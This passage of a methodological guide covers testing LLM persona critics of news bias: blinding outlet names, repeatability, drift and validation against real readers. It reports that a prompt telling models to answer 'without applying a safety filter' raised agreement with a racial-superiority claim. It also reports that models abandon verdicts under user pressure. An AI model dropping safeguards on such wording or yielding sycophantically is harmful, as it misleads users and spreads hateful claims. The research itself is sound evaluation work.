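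Outlet names also changed the summaries that models wrote, including how positively or negatively the summaries described people and organisations. If a critic works from summaries, the operator has to remove the outlet names before the model summarises the text.

### Parties, nationalities and other labels

Party names have a similar effect. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had four models label 200 Austrian policy statements as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. Adding the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name raised the chance of a negative one by 17.2 points. The two centrist parties' names also shifted the models' labels, whereas human coders in an earlier experiment reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models are now old, so the exact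 figures may not apply to current ones.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether models rate a statement differently when told its author's nationality. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics, then each rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source, and the others attributed the statement to a model, to "a person", or to a person from China, France or the US.

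When no source was given, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of models. This high agreement is less surprising because the statements were the models' own answers about the right position to hold. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop was in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics. On international politics, agreement fell by 14 points in Grok 2 and by less than 3 in OpenAI's o3-mini.

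In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 per cent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0 per cent when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with an argument for universal healthcare similarly fell from 95 per cent to 0 when the argument was attributed to an American.

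Germani and Spitale suggest that the model infers what the author is likely to believe, then judges the statement from that position. If so, a byline can act as a second persona. A model told to read as a conservative might partly switch to the viewpoint it associates with the author. The evidence for this is mainly the models' own explanations, which may not describe what produced the ratings.

Newer models don't react to every label. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 news comments labelled as written by a human, by an AI or by both. The models' ratings of the comments' logic did not differ significantly between any two labels. People, however, rated faulty arguments 3.35 on a five-point scale when they were labelled as human-written and 2.40 when they had no label. The result doesn't show that these models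 would ignore a politician's name, because the topics were politically neutral, the labels weren't partisan and the task was narrower than judging slant.

### Blinding the rent item

Whether to hide names depends on the critic's job. A simulated reader should see who published an article, because real readers usually do and their reaction to the name is part of the forecast. A critic that applies written criteria should normally start without names.

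Suppose the rent item appeared in a fictional newspaper called the Eastside Patriot. The operator could blind and test it like this:

1. **Remove the outlet.** Delete the newspaper's name, the reporter's byline, the web address, the logo and any mention of the newspaper in the text. Send plain text instead of a screenshot.
2. **Replace names in the story with roles.** Use the same placeholder for the same person throughout, and record that the original gave a name.
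3. **Check for leaks.** In a separate conversation, ask the model to guess the outlet and its politics from the blinded text.
4. **Judge the text without names.** Run the persona and the no-persona baseline on the blinded version, and save both verdicts.
5. **Put the outlet's name back.** Run both again with the real outlet, then with one from the other side. These false attributions should never leave the test.

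The blinded item might read:

> The city council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to cap yearly rent increases at 3 per cent. Tenants who had packed the chamber cheered. "My kids can finish school here," said PERSON A (named), a nurse who rents on the east side. GROUP B (named), which represents property owners, called the cap a mistake and said it may sue.

The final step checks whether a shift in ratings after the outlet is named comes from the persona or from the underlying model. If adding the Patriot's name moves the ratings of both the conservative critic and the baseline two points to the right, the persona isn't responsible, but it probably is if only the conservative critic's rating moves. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of Germani and Spitale's work, also recommends running each question with and without the source.

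Hiding the written name in a screenshot may not be enough, because a logo can also affect a model's judgement. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave image-reading models the same articles under different mastheads and asked whether each was a credible news source. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the probability of "yes" was above 99 per cent under The New York Times and about 1 per cent under the National Enquirer. With the written name hidden, the logo alone had a smaller but still very large effect. Some response to the masthead was reasonable because the question was about the source, but the masthead also outweighed signs of good or bad sourcing in the articles themselves.

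Telling the model to ignore the outlet may not be enough. Liao and Cao cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which twelve models kept their preferences for certain sources despite such an instruction. Deleting the name is safer but has its own problems.

### When blinding fails or removes too much

The content can reveal who is speaking. A post that promises to spend public money probably comes from the government, whether or not it says so. The keyword check in the Spanish study missed many posts like this, so the 46 per cent it flagged is a minimum. Placeholders can also reveal the author's side. In posts by Feijóo and Abascal, the placeholder for a party leader almost always stood for Sánchez, so an attack on that placeholder is a strong clue.

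Even without names, the personas' average verdict was 0.47 on Sánchez's posts, 0.28 on Feijóo's and −0.35 on Abascal's. The low score for Abascal may reflect what he wrote, or the model may have recognised him as the author. Yeste and colleagues didn't test whether the model could identify who wrote each post. If it did recognise some authors, the change in verdict when a name is added would understate the effect of knowing the author.

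More thorough blinding can make a text meaningless. Yeste and colleagues kept the names of other politicians because many posts, especially those about corruption, would have meant little without them. Names can also clarify what a sentence means. One of the Austrian statements, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", could mean quite different things coming from the Greens and from the Freedom Party, so using the party's name to interpret it isn't necessarily a mistake.

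A media critic may also need names to find a fault. If Dana Ruiz, the nurse in the rent item, also ran the campaign for the cap and the newspaper didn't mention it, that would be a serious omission, but no critic could discover it from "PERSON A". The placeholders also have to show whether each source was named. Without the word "named", the conservative critic couldn't object that an article identified the tenants it quoted but left the owners anonymous.

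The operator can keep this evidence by asking for two verdicts. The critic first judges the blinded text, and the operator saves the result. The critic then sees the names and may revise its verdict, but only by citing a specific fact that the names reveal. For example, it could cite the fact that the quoted tenant ran the campaign, which anyone could check. The Eastside Patriot being a right-wing newspaper would not be a valid reason, because that isn't a fact about this article.

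## Testing whether the verdict is repeatable

Suppose the conservative critic's rating of the rent item moves by two points when the operator adds the Eastside Patriot's name. One run with the name and one without can't show that the name caused the change, because the rating might have moved anyway. Even with a fixed instruction, the verdict depends on chance, on the rest of the conversation and on which model the provider is running that day, so each of these needs its own test.

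| What can change the verdict | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Run the same instruction and article 20 times, each in a fresh conversation | Verdicts vary about as much within a persona as between personas |
| Rewording | Write at least five versions of the instruction that mean the same thing | The gap between two personas disappears or changes direction |
| Answer format | Reverse the order of the options, or ask for a number instead of a label | The verdict follows an option's position instead of its meaning |
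| Order of texts | Judge the same article first, in the middle and last in a batch | The verdict depends on which articles came before |
| Long conversation | Repeat one article after 10, 50 and 100 exchanges | The verdict moves towards the no-persona baseline |
| Model update | Judge a fixed set of articles again every month | Verdicts change more than they do between two runs on the same day |

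### Random sampling

A model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If it assigns 60 per cent to "left" and 40 per cent to "fair", two runs will disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

*Answering the persona, not the person* put 15 survey questions to GPT-5-mini three times under each of 1,000 personas. Two answers to the same question under the same persona matched in 70.5 per cent of cases, and all three matched in 57.9 per cent. Models that judge texts can be about as inconsistent. On one benchmark in *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3 per cent of the time.

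A high share of identical answers can also mislead. When GPT-5-mini rated its personas' interest in politics, 92.1 per cent of the pairs matched, mainly because it answered "quite interested" for nearly nine personas in ten. A critic that found a slight left lean in every article would look repeatable for the same reason.

Some models repeat their answers much more consistently than others. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 different personas, ten times each. The questionnaire asks how much concerns such as fairness, loyalty and authority matter, on a scale from 0 to 5. The typical spread of repeated answers (the standard deviation) was about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, and 0.3 for the least consistent ones, including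 Grok 4. Nearly all of this difference was explained by which company made the model. The models differed much less in how far the personas moved their answers, by a factor of 1.6 at most.

In an older experiment with a version of the same questionnaire, Münker (2025), *Political Bias in LLMs*, surveyed openly available models 50 times each with no persona and as a conservative, a liberal and a moderate. Across the seven models with published figures, the average variance of repeated answers ranged from 0.030 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.425 for Qwen 72B. The "moderate" persona was the least stable, with an average variance of 0.372, compared with 0.237 for "conservative", 0.184 for "liberal" and 0.150 without a persona. Münker suggests that the word "moderate" is ambiguous.

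But most of that result came from one model, Qwen 72B, which had a variance of 1.122 as a moderate. Without it, the averages are 0.25 for "moderate" and 0.26 for "conservative". "Moderate" was the least stable condition in only three of the seven models. The sample prompt also listed labels from 0 to 5 but then asked for a number from 1 to 5, which may have added some variation. Münker also found that the models' answers were closer to those of human liberals than to those of human conservatives. The newer experiment by Costa and colleagues can't show whether moderates are less stable, because its personas had no political labels.

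Estimates of how much variation is due to chance differ widely. In *Stable Personas* (2026), which simulated people with different levels of ADHD symptoms, the persona explained about 90 per cent of the variance and differences between repeated conversations explained about 7 per cent. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which measured features of the models' writing, the persona's share averaged between 17 and 51 per cent, depending on the model. These shares depend on which personas were compared, so an operator has to measure the variation for the personas in use.

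An operator can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. At 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. This can hide uncertainty without removing it. A model that gives "left" a 51 per cent probability and "fair" 49 per cent will answer "left" almost every time, but if a trivial rewording reverses those figures, it will answer "fair" almost every time. Debevc and colleagues found that, in the four largest models they tested, answers became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt as the temperature fell, while the total variation stayed about the same.

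### Twenty verdicts under each persona

In this invented example, two critics each rate the rent item 20 times on a scale from −5 (strongly biased to the left) to 5 (strongly biased to the right). The table shows how many times each critic gave each rating.

| Rating | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative critic | 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Progressive critic | 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

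The averages are −1.8 and −0.8, so the gap is 1.0. The standard deviations are 0.83 and 0.95. The uncertainty in the gap (its standard error) and the usual 95 per cent margin are:

- Standard error: √(0.83²/20 + 0.95²/20) = 0.28
- Margin: 2 × 0.28 = 0.56

The gap is therefore between about 0.4 and 1.6, so the operator can report that the conservative critic rates this item further left. If the progressive critic had averaged −1.4 with the same spread, the gap would have been 0.4, which is smaller than the margin and therefore too small to report.

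Running each critic only once would have been an unreliable way to detect even the larger gap. If we take one of these ratings from each critic, about 35 per cent of the possible pairs show a tie or a gap in the wrong direction.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. With enough runs, even a trivial gap will exceed its margin, so the operator should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

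### Rewording the instruction

The 20 runs measure chance variation under only one wording. Suppose the operator writes four more versions of both instructions and repeats the test with each. The five gaps, again invented, are 1.0, 0.3, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.5. They average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.48. With only five values, the multiplier for the margin is about 2.8 instead of 2, so the margin is 2.8 × 0.48/√5 = 0.6. The gap could be from −0.1 to 1.1. Because that range includes zero, the result that looked clear under the first wording isn't clear across all five.

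In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026), Debevc and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They gave the Political Compass Test to four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion. Each model answered without a persona and as a left-libertarian, a right-libertarian, a left-authoritarian, a right-authoritarian and a centrist. For each of these conditions, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer format and persona description.

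Changing the language alone often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the compass's 20-point scale. Strong personas moved the models much further. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on the economic axis without a persona, 6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire capitalism and −7.4 as a Marxist. The effect of a strong persona would therefore still be visible if the wording changed, but the effect of a mild one might not be.

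Some persona descriptions were short labels, and others were several sentences about economic and social principles. The more detailed descriptions usually moved the larger models further from the position they took without a persona, but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. A large model used as a critic can therefore behave differently depending on whether its persona is a label or a detailed description of the same politics.

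The researchers also told the models that they were taking a political test. Most runs moved slightly towards the centre, though some combinations of model and persona hardly moved or went the other way. An operator who mentions a bias test in the instruction may therefore get milder verdicts than the critic would give in normal use.

Another addition to the prompt, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had less predictable effects. The researchers tested it in a chat format, in which the model answered in its own words before choosing an option. They used four Gemma models and ran each of four Qwen models with reasoning on and off, giving 12 variants. With what appear to be the four non-centrist personas, that makes 48 comparisons. In each, they checked whether the added words moved the model's answers towards the politics of its assigned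 persona.

In 18 of the 48 comparisons the answers clearly moved towards the persona's politics, in 15 they clearly moved away, and in 15 the direction was unclear. A move was clear if its 95 per cent margin excluded zero. If the wording had no effect, only two or three comparisons should have passed that test by chance. So the wording mattered, but it improved some personas and made others worse.

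This probably happened because the words made models agree more with whatever statement they were given. Without a persona, agreement with a claim of racial superiority rose by 1.3 steps on a four-step scale, and agreement with a claim about astrology by 1.2. A persona has to agree with some statements and reject others, so a general push towards agreement can't suit every statement. Telling a media critic to take an article's claims at face value might have a similar effect.

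A codebook critic needs the rewording test too. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), models graded student essays using written criteria and then a paraphrase of those criteria. The ranking of the models from harshest to most lenient barely changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed a good deal in English (0.56).

### Answer format and the order of texts

A model that always picked the first option on the Political Compass Test, "strongly disagree", would score 4.4 points towards authoritarianism regardless of what the statements said. Debevc and colleagues cancelled out this effect by reversing the options and their letters in some runs. The smallest Gemma model then scored near the centre, but only because its answers leaned left or right no more consistently than guesses would. A critic that rates every article as centrist may likewise be failing at the task.

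Asking a model to reason before it answers can change both the spread and the average of its answers. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen models' positions on the social axis varied about half as much between prompts, but their economic positions moved 0.33 points to the left. The two modes also used different sampling settings, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

When a model compares two texts, their order can matter. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that labels shifted when the researchers swapped the two texts, and when they asked for judgements separately instead of together.

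Earlier verdicts in the same conversation may also affect later ones. In *AMEL* (2026), models judged 21 items in one conversation. When the clearly positive items came first and the clearly negative ones last, the probability of a "no" rose from 0.07 to 1 by the fourteenth item. Part of that rise reflects the items themselves, which got worse. When positive and negative items alternated, the probability showed no significant trend, although the models were more negative overall. This is another reason to start a fresh conversation for every article.

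### Long conversations

Some operators will want to discuss articles with the critic instead of collecting isolated verdicts. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters through conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models kept to their characters less and less, and their answers to a personality test moved towards those they gave without a persona. The conversations were well within the length the models could handle, so the persona instruction hadn't been cut off. The models generally drifted more when users brought practical tasks, such as judging articles, than when users interviewed the character about itself.

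A possible reason is that the instruction makes up less and less of the text the model is processing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this explanation and cites an experiment in which drift appeared within eight rounds. The no-persona baseline can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over up to 15 turns and found that the models stayed close to their usual assistant character in coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

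A verdict can also change when a user argues with the model. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), only 31.5 per cent of the conversations ended with the same verdict after five turns as after the first. A persona seems to do little to prevent this. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the persona in the system prompt explained up to 25 per cent of the variance in a model's position, but at most 1.3 per cent of the variance in how far a user could move it. An editor who disputes the conservative critic's verdict on the rent item may therefore persuade the critic to change it, so the operator should record the first verdict before any discussion.

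### A persona that changes only the voice

A critic can sound conservative in every run and still give the verdicts it would give without a persona. Personascope (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tests to measure separately how fully a model adopts a persona and how much its behaviour changes. The first score, from 0 to 1, measures how fully the model claims to be the persona and keeps to it under pressure. The second measures how far its behaviour changes on questions about values, mostly towards harmful answers.

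With the bare instruction "You are Lord Voldemort", GPT-4.1 scored 0.85 for identity but only 0.18 for changed behaviour. A longer instruction that also required it to answer every question in character raised the scores to 0.99 and 0.64. Three other wordings with a similar clause gave behaviour scores between 0.56 and 0.66, and a second model acting as judge scored the original longer instruction at 0.58, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing or one judge. But it varies by model. With a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.35 for identity, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B.

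The experiment's personas were mostly villains, and its behaviour score would miss a harmless change of politics. Marie Curie, the benign persona, scored near zero even when the model fully adopted her identity. The experiment still suggests a check for media critics. "You are a conservative media critic" resembles its bare instruction, so an operator could compare that prompt with a version that adds "Judge every article as this person would". If the tone changes but the ratings match those given without a persona, the persona affects only the writing style.

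### When the model changes under the same name

Most operators access a model by name through a provider's service. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the provider can change how it delivers the model, or replace the model entirely, without changing the name. An earlier test result then no longer describes the critic, and operators cannot tell this from the result itself.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Choosing a dated version may not prevent this. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), the effect under study averaged 1.18 over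 eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026, and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June. The researchers had checked that the procedure and the model name were the same, and they attribute the change to an unannounced update. However, this is one case, and a software fault that the check missed could also produce eight exact zeros.

Announced updates are easier to study. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays, and every update changed how harshly the model graded. The largest shift was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower on a scale of 1,000. A media critic that became stricter in this way would make a newspaper look more biased from one month to the next, even if the newspaper hadn't changed.

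Sunkavalli also tested a remedy, grading the same 20 essays under both versions. This reliably detected four of the five shifts, but the smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. An operator can do the same with a fixed set of articles, but first needs to know how often the critic gives a different verdict on the same article when nothing has changed. In an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the same version gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. If a critic normally changes 7 verdicts in 100, 8 changed verdicts after a month are not evidence of an update.

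### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

A critic could pass all six tests and still misjudge every article. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 chatbot answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave 97.3 per cent of the answers the same score all three times, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3 per cent. But their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people, who agreed almost perfectly with one another. Llama's scores were also an average of 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Averaging more runs wouldn't fix an error like this, because every run is wrong in the same direction.

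A persona can also be consistently wrong. When the models in the study by Debevc and colleagues played a left-authoritarian, 74 per cent of their economic answers were left-wing, but only 48 per cent of their social answers were authoritarian, about what guessing would produce. These averages exclude the smallest model. The pattern held across hundreds of prompt combinations, so rewording the prompts further would not have corrected it.

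Repeated runs can't stand in for a group of readers either. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the persona left some of the variation among real people unexplained. Running GPT-5-mini repeatedly under the same persona produced only 12 per cent as much variation as that. So if 18 of 20 runs of the conservative critic call the rent item biased, that doesn't mean 90 per cent of conservatives would.

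## Checking the persona against the people it claims to represent

To find out what share of conservatives would call the rent item biased, someone has to ask conservatives. People who call a conservative persona accurate can mean that its answers match what real conservatives say, that its answers match the published positions of a conservative party or school of thought, or that its statements about the article are true.

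Each meaning has to be checked against a different source: a survey, a party programme or the article itself. Suppose an operator surveys 100 conservative readers of the rent item and looks up the local conservative party's programme. The results in this table are fictional.

| What the persona writes | Conservative readers | Party programme | The article |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The paper ignored the owners." | 55 of 100 agree | No position | False: the item reports their objection |
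| "The council should scrap the cap." | 38 of 100 agree | Matches | Not a claim about the article |
| "Only the tenant gets a direct quotation." | 8 of 100 noticed this | No position | True |

The complaint about ignoring the owners is a good prediction of what readers would say, but it is false. The call to scrap the cap follows the party's programme, although most of these readers disagree with it. The remark about quotations is correct, but hardly any of the readers would have made it. An operator who reports that a persona is "90 per cent accurate" therefore has to say whether its answers were checked against readers' views, the party's programme or the facts.

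### Matching a party's positions

Party positions are the easiest to check because parties publish them. Before German elections, a public agency puts 38 policy statements to the parties, which answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". Voters can then answer the same statements on the Wahl-O-Mat website and see which party they are closest to. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) used 418 of these statements, from 11 elections, to test six commercial models playing German politicians.

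The score works as it does on the website. A model gets 1 point for giving the same answer as the party, half a point if only one of them is neutral, and 0 for the opposite answer. If it gets 1 point on 20 of 38 statements, half a point on 8 and 0 on 10, its alignment with the party is (20 + 4)/38, or 63 per cent. The researchers counted refusals as neutral, so a model that refused every time would score at least 50 per cent with every party.

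In a 2024 version of the study, Batzner and colleagues gave each model a politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education. When the prompt named Friedrich Merz, who then led the centre-right CDU-CSU group in parliament, alignment with the CDU-CSU rose by 8.7 percentage points. Alignment also rose with the liberal FDP and the right-wing AfD, and fell with the three parties to the left. The persona moved the answers in the expected direction, but the models kept part of their default lean towards the left and the Greens.

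The researchers expected "You are Friedrich Merz" to replace the default lean and "I am Friedrich Merz" only to soften it, but the two prompts had about the same effect. The 2025 version concludes that the models were adapting to a persona and not flattering the user. Equal effects don't establish this, since a model could adopt a role in response to the first prompt and flatter the user in response to the second.

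The models also had limited ability to reproduce the parties' positions accurately, particularly those of centrist parties. A persona can therefore depart from its party's programme because the model lacks accurate information about it. An operator who wants a party's view can put the relevant passages of its programme in the prompt. Even a perfect score would show only that the persona's answers match the party's official ones, which its voters may not share.

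### Two experiments on rewritten headlines

Testing a persona against real readers takes more work. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) did this in two preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They tested whether a model could rewrite liberal headlines so that conservatives would trust them more, and whether simulated readers would predict the result.

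They started with 20 opinion headlines and teasers from MSNBC and kept the ten that 121 conservatives had rated least trustworthy. In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". Then 176 Republicans read all ten headlines, each randomly shown in its original or softened form. They rated how much they trusted each one, whether it told the whole story and whether they were open to its perspective. Later, they rated how biased it was against conservatives.

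Feroz and Kunst also created a simulated reader to match each person. The prompt gave o3-mini the person's age, gender and race, their familiarity with each headline's topic, and their scores for trust in the media, mental flexibility and attachment to other conservatives. Each simulated reader was given the same versions as the matching person.

The second experiment used the same ten headlines, but this time let o3-mini change their framing to suit "a conservative communication style". For example, it turned a claim that an executive order was a licence to discriminate into a report that others viewed the order as permitting discrimination. The participants were 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, with 332 simulated readers, one for each person with complete data.

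The table shows how much each rewrite changed conservatives' ratings. The bias scale runs from 0 to 6 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | New framing: people | New framing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
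| Openness to the perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Milder words had four clear effects on the simulated readers, but none of these effects was distinguishable from zero in people. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five more OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and each wrongly predicted all four effects. An editor who relied on any of these models would have expected conservatives to trust the softened headlines more.

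A separate group of 100 conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the softened ones slightly less biased, at 59.4 on a 100-point scale compared with 63.1. The models may have been as sensitive to wording as someone comparing two drafts, but the experiments didn't test this. Familiarity with a topic also affected people's trust much more than the models' trust. A rise of one standard deviation in familiarity raised people's trust in the headline by 0.87 points and the o3-mini readers' trust by 0.03.

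The new framing worked on conservatives, and the simulated readers correctly predicted that it would work better than milder wording. Their predictions were close for trustworthiness, but the change they predicted in perceived bias was about two and a half times the real one. Three of the six models (o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) also wrongly predicted that the rewrite would put liberals off. Real liberals trusted the rewritten headlines slightly more, by 0.14 points.

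The models also misjudged which people would respond most. The new framing raised trust by 0.36 points among real readers with low trust in the media and by 0.17 among those with high trust. Among o3-mini's simulated conservatives, the effect was instead smaller for those with low trust (0.39) than for those with high trust (0.70). All six models also predicted larger gains in trust and openness among people strongly attached to their political side, but attachment made no measurable difference among real readers.

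The results come from ten opinion headlines chosen because conservatives distrusted them, so full articles or milder news might produce different results. Some of the rewrites may also have changed the content. When other conservatives compared the two versions, they reported a changed factual claim in 38 per cent of judgements for rewrites with new framing and 24 per cent for those with milder words. The effects stayed the same when Feroz and Kunst controlled for how similar in meaning people found the versions. All the models came from OpenAI, and GPT-5 overestimated most on three of the four ratings, so using a newer model didn't fix the problem. Feroz and Kunst also cite evidence of exaggeration beyond headlines. In a replication of 156 psychology experiments, models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects but generally made them too large.

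### Agreeing with experts or with a political camp

A test of a persona should use questions on which the political camps disagree. Otherwise, as ratings of news outlets show, a persona can pass even if it resembles its own camp no more than any other.

For *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) sent 22,560 prompts to Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B. The prompts asked for the political bias or the credibility of 27 American and 20 German outlets, and assigned no persona. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, which they treated as expert ratings, and with surveys that report each political camp's answers separately.

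The table gives the rank correlations for the American outlets. Negative values mean that two raters tended to put the outlets in opposite orders.

| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, three models | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Bias, experts | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Credibility, three models | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
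| Credibility, experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

All three camps largely agreed with the experts about which outlets lean left or right. A Republican persona that ranked outlets by political bias would therefore match Republicans' ratings well even if it had copied the experts. Credibility is a much better test because Republicans trust different outlets. With only 27 outlets, a correlation generally has to be above about 0.38 to be distinguishable from zero, so the models' default ratings showed no clear relationship to Republicans' trust in the outlets.

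The German results were similar. The models' bias ratings correlated at 0.89 or more with those of all seven camps, but their credibility ratings correlated at only 0.17 to 0.43 with those of people who reject mainstream media.

The models may have agreed with the experts partly because they had seen the experts' ratings in training. GPT-OSS named AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in 1.8 per cent of its explanations, and Llama occasionally did too. Wenzel Neves and colleagues also point out that the experts agreed more with the left than with the right on credibility. A model could therefore seem to take the Democrats' side merely by repeating expert opinion.

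Yang and Menczer compared the ratings from their Republican role with experts' ratings, not Republicans', so their experiment can't show whether the role made the models rate as Republicans do or exaggerate Republicans' views. Comparing the role's ratings with surveys like these could show which it did.

### Caricature and flattening

A persona can shift a model's judgements in the right direction and still misrepresent its group. It can caricature the group by exaggerating the traits that distinguish it from others, or flatten it by giving its members too little variety of opinion. These errors often occur together, and *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) uses "caricature" for both, but they need different checks.

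In this fictional example, 100 conservative readers and two sets of simulated readers rate the rent item, again from −5 (left) to 5 (right).

| Rating | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real readers | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30 | −1 |
| Flattened persona | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −1 |
| Caricatured persona | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The flattened persona has the right average, so a check of averages would miss the problem. The Wasserstein distance, for example, would detect it. This is the average distance the ratings have to move to turn one set into the other. Matching the real readers means moving 60 of the flattened persona's 100 ratings one step, so its distance is 0.6. All of the caricatured persona's ratings have to move two steps, so its distance is 2.

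*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) compared personas with American partisans and found both faults. It used three surveys about the parties, because models might answer as outsiders imagine a group would and not as its members do. The first covered how moral, intelligent, hard-working and open-minded respondents think each party's supporters are. The second covered how willing they think each party is to subvert democracy. The third compared what partisans feel with what their opponents think they feel.

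The flattening shows up in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within them. Dividing the gap by d therefore recovers that spread. In ratings of Democrats' character, the gap between the two parties' supporters looked like this:

- People: gap 1.63, d 2.21, so the spread is 1.63 / 2.21 = 0.74
- GPT-4o: gap 1.26, d 3.63, so the spread is 1.26 / 3.63 = 0.35

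GPT-4o's Democratic and Republican personas differed less from each other than real Democrats and Republicans did. Within each party, the personas also varied less than half as much as the real people. The model first wrote expert-style reflections on each persona's life story and then reasoned towards an answer, so a more elaborate procedure doesn't guarantee more variety.

The caricature was clearest in the third survey. Americans already exaggerate how extreme the other side's feelings are, by 1.18 points in the Republican half of the data. Qwen2 72B, given personas written as lists of demographic questions and answers, produced an exaggeration of 4.45 points. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same kind of list, wrongly showed partisans underestimating how extreme the other side's feelings are.

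Short personas can also make the parties too similar. Given the list, Mistral Small produced a gap of only 0.05 in ratings of Democrats' character, compared with 1.63 among humans. Not every persona exaggerates, so an operator can't correct the verdicts by moving them all towards the centre.

### How far detailed backstories help

Kang and colleagues' remedy was to replace the list with a life story in the form of an interview. The method has four steps:

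1. A model answers up to ten open questions from an oral history project, such as a request to describe its life, and each answer takes account of the earlier ones.
2. A second model rejects answers that contradict the story or contain stray text, and the first model tries again.
3. The researchers ask each finished character about age, education, income, race, gender and party.
4. They match characters to the people who took the original survey, and have a model answer the survey as each character.

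They produced about 40,000 backstories this way. They used models without the usual training to be a helpful assistant, because that training tends to make answers more uniform.

Kang and colleagues report that the method brought the distribution of answers up to 87 per cent closer to people's, measured by Wasserstein distance. Most gains were smaller. For Mistral Small on the survey about character, the distance fell from 0.174 with the list of questions and answers to 0.080 for Democrats, and from 0.215 to 0.136 for Republicans. An older method that used shorter life stories reached 0.103 and 0.137, so the longer interviews added almost nothing for Republicans. On Qwen2.5 72B, the longer interviews did worse than the shorter stories for Republicans (0.140 against 0.083).

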